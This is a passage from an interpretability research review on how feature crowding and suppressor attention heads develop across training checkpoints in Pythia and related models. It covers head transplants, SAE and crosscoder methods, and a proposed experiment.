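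Matching checkpoints on loss controls for some of that general progress. Because loss falls through most of a run, the experimenter needs two runs that differ in crowding, such as models with residual streams of different widths. The experimenter then compares checkpoints at which the two models have the same loss. A suppressor should be stronger in the more crowded model.

Two checkpoints with the same loss may differ in a particular skill. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, Pythia-160M's loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68 nats. Dahiya and Blondin found that, over the same period, its accuracy at one task fell well below chance and then recovered. The experimenter should therefore match checkpoints on the relevant skill as well as on loss.

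Sometimes a single run includes a period when a skill barely changes. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) found that Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50 percent to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed level until 286 billion. If a component serves only this skill, it should change little after 4 billion tokens. However, the features the model used for agreement kept changing during the plateau, so such a component might change too.

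### A task component with the timing of a suppressor

Dahiya and Blondin used the same task as the study of name mover heads, in which the correct continuation is "Mary" because John is giving the drink. Early in training, Pythia models rank "John", the name that occurs twice, above "Mary". At step 2,000, Pythia-160M ranks the correct name higher on only 32 percent of prompts.

Some heads are already copying the repeated name at this point. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced those heads' outputs with their average over prompts without a repeated name, the preference for the right name rose by 0.80 logits. The head that later does most to lower the logit of "John" is still almost inactive. It puts 0.9 percent of its attention on the second "John" at step 2,000, 85 percent at step 3,000 and 93 percent at the end of training. Its direct effect on the repeated name's logit goes from −0.03 to −1.34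 and then to −6.22.

This head is a task component by the definitions used here, because "John" really is in the text and a model with a dimension for every feature would still have to prefer "Mary". The head appears after the signal it suppresses, as an interference filter should, so an experimenter who looked only at the order of events could mistake it for a filter. Its growth also coincides with the recovery of the skill, which would be a reason to doubt that interpretation.

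Dahiya and Blondin do not claim to know why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once there is something to suppress, or the training data may determine the order. They suggest changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression. A study of interference would need the same kind of intervention, for example one that delays crowding without changing how the skill develops.

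### Moving a component between checkpoints

Dahiya and Blondin also transplanted the mature head's query, key, value and output weights into the same head at the early checkpoint, left everything else unchanged, and ran the model normally. In Pythia-160M, the average preference for the right name rose from −0.75 to +0.85 logits, which is 35 percent of the way to the final value of 3.79. In the 410M and 1B models, the transplant closed 68 and 41 percent of the gap.

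The improvement was specific to this head. Transplanting eight other heads together closed −5 to 11 percent of the gap. The early head also differed from the mature one in more than strength, because multiplying its output by 16 raised the preference in Pythia-160M only to −0.54.

An experimenter could test for interference suppression by moving a mature component to a checkpoint with little cross-talk. A suppressor should help little on ordinary text, because it has few false readings to remove, but it should still remove a false reading that the experimenter injects. A task component should improve performance on its task, as the name-suppressing head did, provided the other components it depends on are already in place.

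Transplants into an early checkpoint are hard to interpret because the early network may represent the same features along different directions. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found that most feature directions changed drastically around step 1,000, so that the directions before and after were nearly at right angles. They rotated more slowly after that, and the final directions still resembled those just after the change. This resemblance may explain why Dahiya and Blondin's transplants of heads into checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 worked. A component moved to step 128 would probably read the wrong directions, so its failure to suppress anything would not be evidence about its purpose.

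One possible remedy is to run the same texts through both checkpoints, find the rotation that best maps one set of activations onto the other, and apply it to the component's input and output weights when moving the component between checkpoints. The experimenter should first check the method on a component with a known function. If that component loses its function entirely when moved, the test cannot distinguish a suppressor from a component that is incompatible with the network it was moved into.

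### Dictionaries that have to span training

Measuring cross-talk at many checkpoints requires feature directions for each one. An SAE trained only on the final checkpoint will miss features that disappeared earlier in training, and it will read the surviving features along their final directions instead of the directions they had at each checkpoint. Readings will tend to be weakest at the earliest checkpoints, so cross-talk may appear to rise during training even if it doesn't.

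Replacing features' directions with those from an earlier checkpoint can raise the loss as much as removing the features. Stecher and colleagues trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and identified 51 features that persisted through most of training. Replacing these features' final decoder vectors with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats, compared with 0.90 nats when the features were removed.

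Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint makes it possible to follow features as their directions change, but the experimenter then has to match features between SAEs that would differ even if the model stayed the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds shared only 30 percent of their features. Stecher and colleagues matched features by when they fire instead of by direction, and required a correlation of at least 0.5 over 20,000 tokens. By this measure, the 51 features' firing patterns were largely settled by step 1,000, while their directions kept changing for most of training. Retraining the SAEs may cause part of the apparent change in direction, so a second SAE trained on the same checkpoint is a necessary control.

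*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) trains a series of SAEs, each initialized with the weights of the previous one. This makes it easier to match features across checkpoints, but an SAE might keep an old feature only because that feature was in its initial weights.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints, like the joint dictionary for activations before and after a component. Each feature has a single activation, based on all the checkpoints, and a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. The length of that vector indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation by training a linear classifier for each feature at each checkpoint. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the lengths, so the classifiers tended to have lower error where the decoder vectors were longer.

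The design affects measures of interference in its own way. In a basic crosscoder, effective interference at checkpoint *c* is

Iᵢⱼ(c) = (dᵢ(c) · dⱼ(c)) E[zᵢ zⱼ]

With a crosscoder, the average product of the activations is the same for every checkpoint, so only the decoder vectors can change the measured interference. The crosscoder that Ge and colleagues used is a partial exception, because a feature needs a stronger signal to become active at a checkpoint where its decoder vector is short. With one fixed SAE, the decoder vectors are the same for every checkpoint and only the activations can change the measured interference, so the two methods could give different histories of interference for the same network.

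A crosscoder can also hide the false readings that a suppressor should remove. If a feature has a false reading at one of 32 checkpoints, the evidence from the other 31 may keep the feature's shared activation at zero. To measure cross-talk, the experimenter should read each checkpoint's activations separately, for example with classifiers like those Ge and colleagues trained.

Features may seem to emerge later than they do, because the crosscoder's training penalty grows with the length of its decoder vectors. Suppose a feature has true strength s at some checkpoint and an activation of 1, and training sets its decoder length n to minimise (s − n)² + λn. The best length is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, the feature is missing from the crosscoder until its strength passes 0.1. Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, but it has a similar effect on weak features.

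The crosscoder also misses more features when the checkpoints are far apart in training. Bayazit and colleagues found that more features never activated in these cases, and that replacing activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by about 0.35 nats, compared with less than 0.2 nats in most other cases. Interference from missing features isn't measured, so the experimenter should use the same spacing between checkpoints when comparing different parts of training.

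For a few features with independent labels, such as the language of a text, the experimenter can train a new classifier for each label at each checkpoint instead of using dictionaries. The label then identifies the feature even if its direction changes between checkpoints.

### When features form in Pythia

Ge and colleagues provide the most detailed record of when crowding might begin. They trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 features for the 768 dimensions of layer 6 in Pythia-160M.

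Most features belonged to one of two groups. Features in the first group existed in the randomly initialised network, weakened and recovered suddenly around step 128, and then gradually faded. Those in the second group began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. The loss had already fallen rapidly before step 1,000, as the model learned how common individual tokens and pairs of tokens are, so a fall in loss is a poor guide to when features begin to crowd.

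To track crowding, they calculated each feature's share of a dimension:

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here d̂ is the decoder vector scaled to length 1. A feature that overlaps with no other has a share of 1, and each feature in the pentagon has a share of 0.4. The total for Pythia-160M fell and then rose around the time the new features formed, eventually reaching about 70 percent of the available dimensions. Pythia-6.9B showed the same trend at a lower level. Ge and colleagues suggest that the network compresses its initial features to make room for new ones.

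This total doesn't show when cross-talk starts. The total for the five pentagon features is 2, which is 100 percent of their two dimensions. Two features at right angles in the same plane also total 2, although they don't interfere. The total measures how evenly features fill the space but doesn't account for how often they are active together. To find when cross-talk starts, the experimenter would have to measure false readings or effective interference at the same checkpoints.

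### Stable regions sharpen during training

Experiments on activation plateaus provide early evidence about how a network's tolerance of disturbances develops. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024) took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token texts. For each pair, they gradually moved the activation after the first layer from its value on one text to its value on the other. They measured how far the last layer's activation moved and divided this distance by its value at the end of the path. If the output changes at a constant rate, the resulting curve has a slope of 1 everywhere. If the whole change happens within a tenth of the path, the slope there is about 10.

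In randomly initialised OLMo models, the curves were nearly straight. They became steeper as training progressed, with long flat parts on either side of a sudden change. The steepening levelled off earlier in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 7 billion. Among fully trained models, larger ones had steeper curves in both the OLMo and Qwen2 families. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

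A steeper median curve could mean that more pairs of texts lie in separate regions or that the boundaries between existing regions have sharpened. Janiak and colleagues mapped a two-dimensional slice between three activations in OLMo-7B at several points in training. A smooth blend of outputs gradually separated into distinct regions with sharp borders, so sharper boundaries explain at least part of the change.

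The interference-suppression hypothesis can explain this result, since a network that packs in more features needs better error correction. The task-computation hypothesis also explains it, because the regions correspond to texts with different likely next words. As the model learns to choose between "quiet" and "a", its output should change more abruptly between such texts, whether or not its features overlap.

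The curves can also steepen without any cancellation if the two final outputs move further apart, as with the ratio that Shinkle and Heimersheim used. The comparison between sizes is also confounded because OLMo-7B has twice as many layers as OLMo-1B and a residual stream twice as wide. Its sharper regions could come from greater depth or capability, and nobody measured whether its features were more crowded.

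Patrawala and colleagues later found that correction between adjacent layers grows during training, but this result is ambiguous in the same way because they did not also measure feature interference.

### Tracking interference and a suppressor together

No published study appears to have measured both feature interference and a candidate suppressor through the same training run. The closest is *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, which follows copy-suppression heads in four Pythia models on 2,000 prompts like the one about Mary and John. It compares suppression strength with "intermediate excess", a measure based on the models' preference for the right name. Intermediate excess does not measure feature overlap, and the paper tests only for an association. Apart from two extra checkpoints per model, its checkpoints jump from step 1,000 to step 5,000, so it could easily miss the order of changes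 like those Dahiya and Blondin saw between steps 2,000 and 3,000.

Combining existing results for Pythia-160M gives a rough timeline in which many features begin to form around step 1,000 and the name-suppressing head becomes active between steps 2,000 and 3,000. This order would fit a head that suppresses interference, but the head's known function is part of the task. Pythia-160M would be practical for a proper test because its checkpoints are public and ten training runs are available. The test would require measuring false readings and suppression coefficients at each checkpoint. Ideally, it would also use new checkpoints every 50 steps between steps 512 and 5,000, where the public ones are too far apart to detect a short lag.
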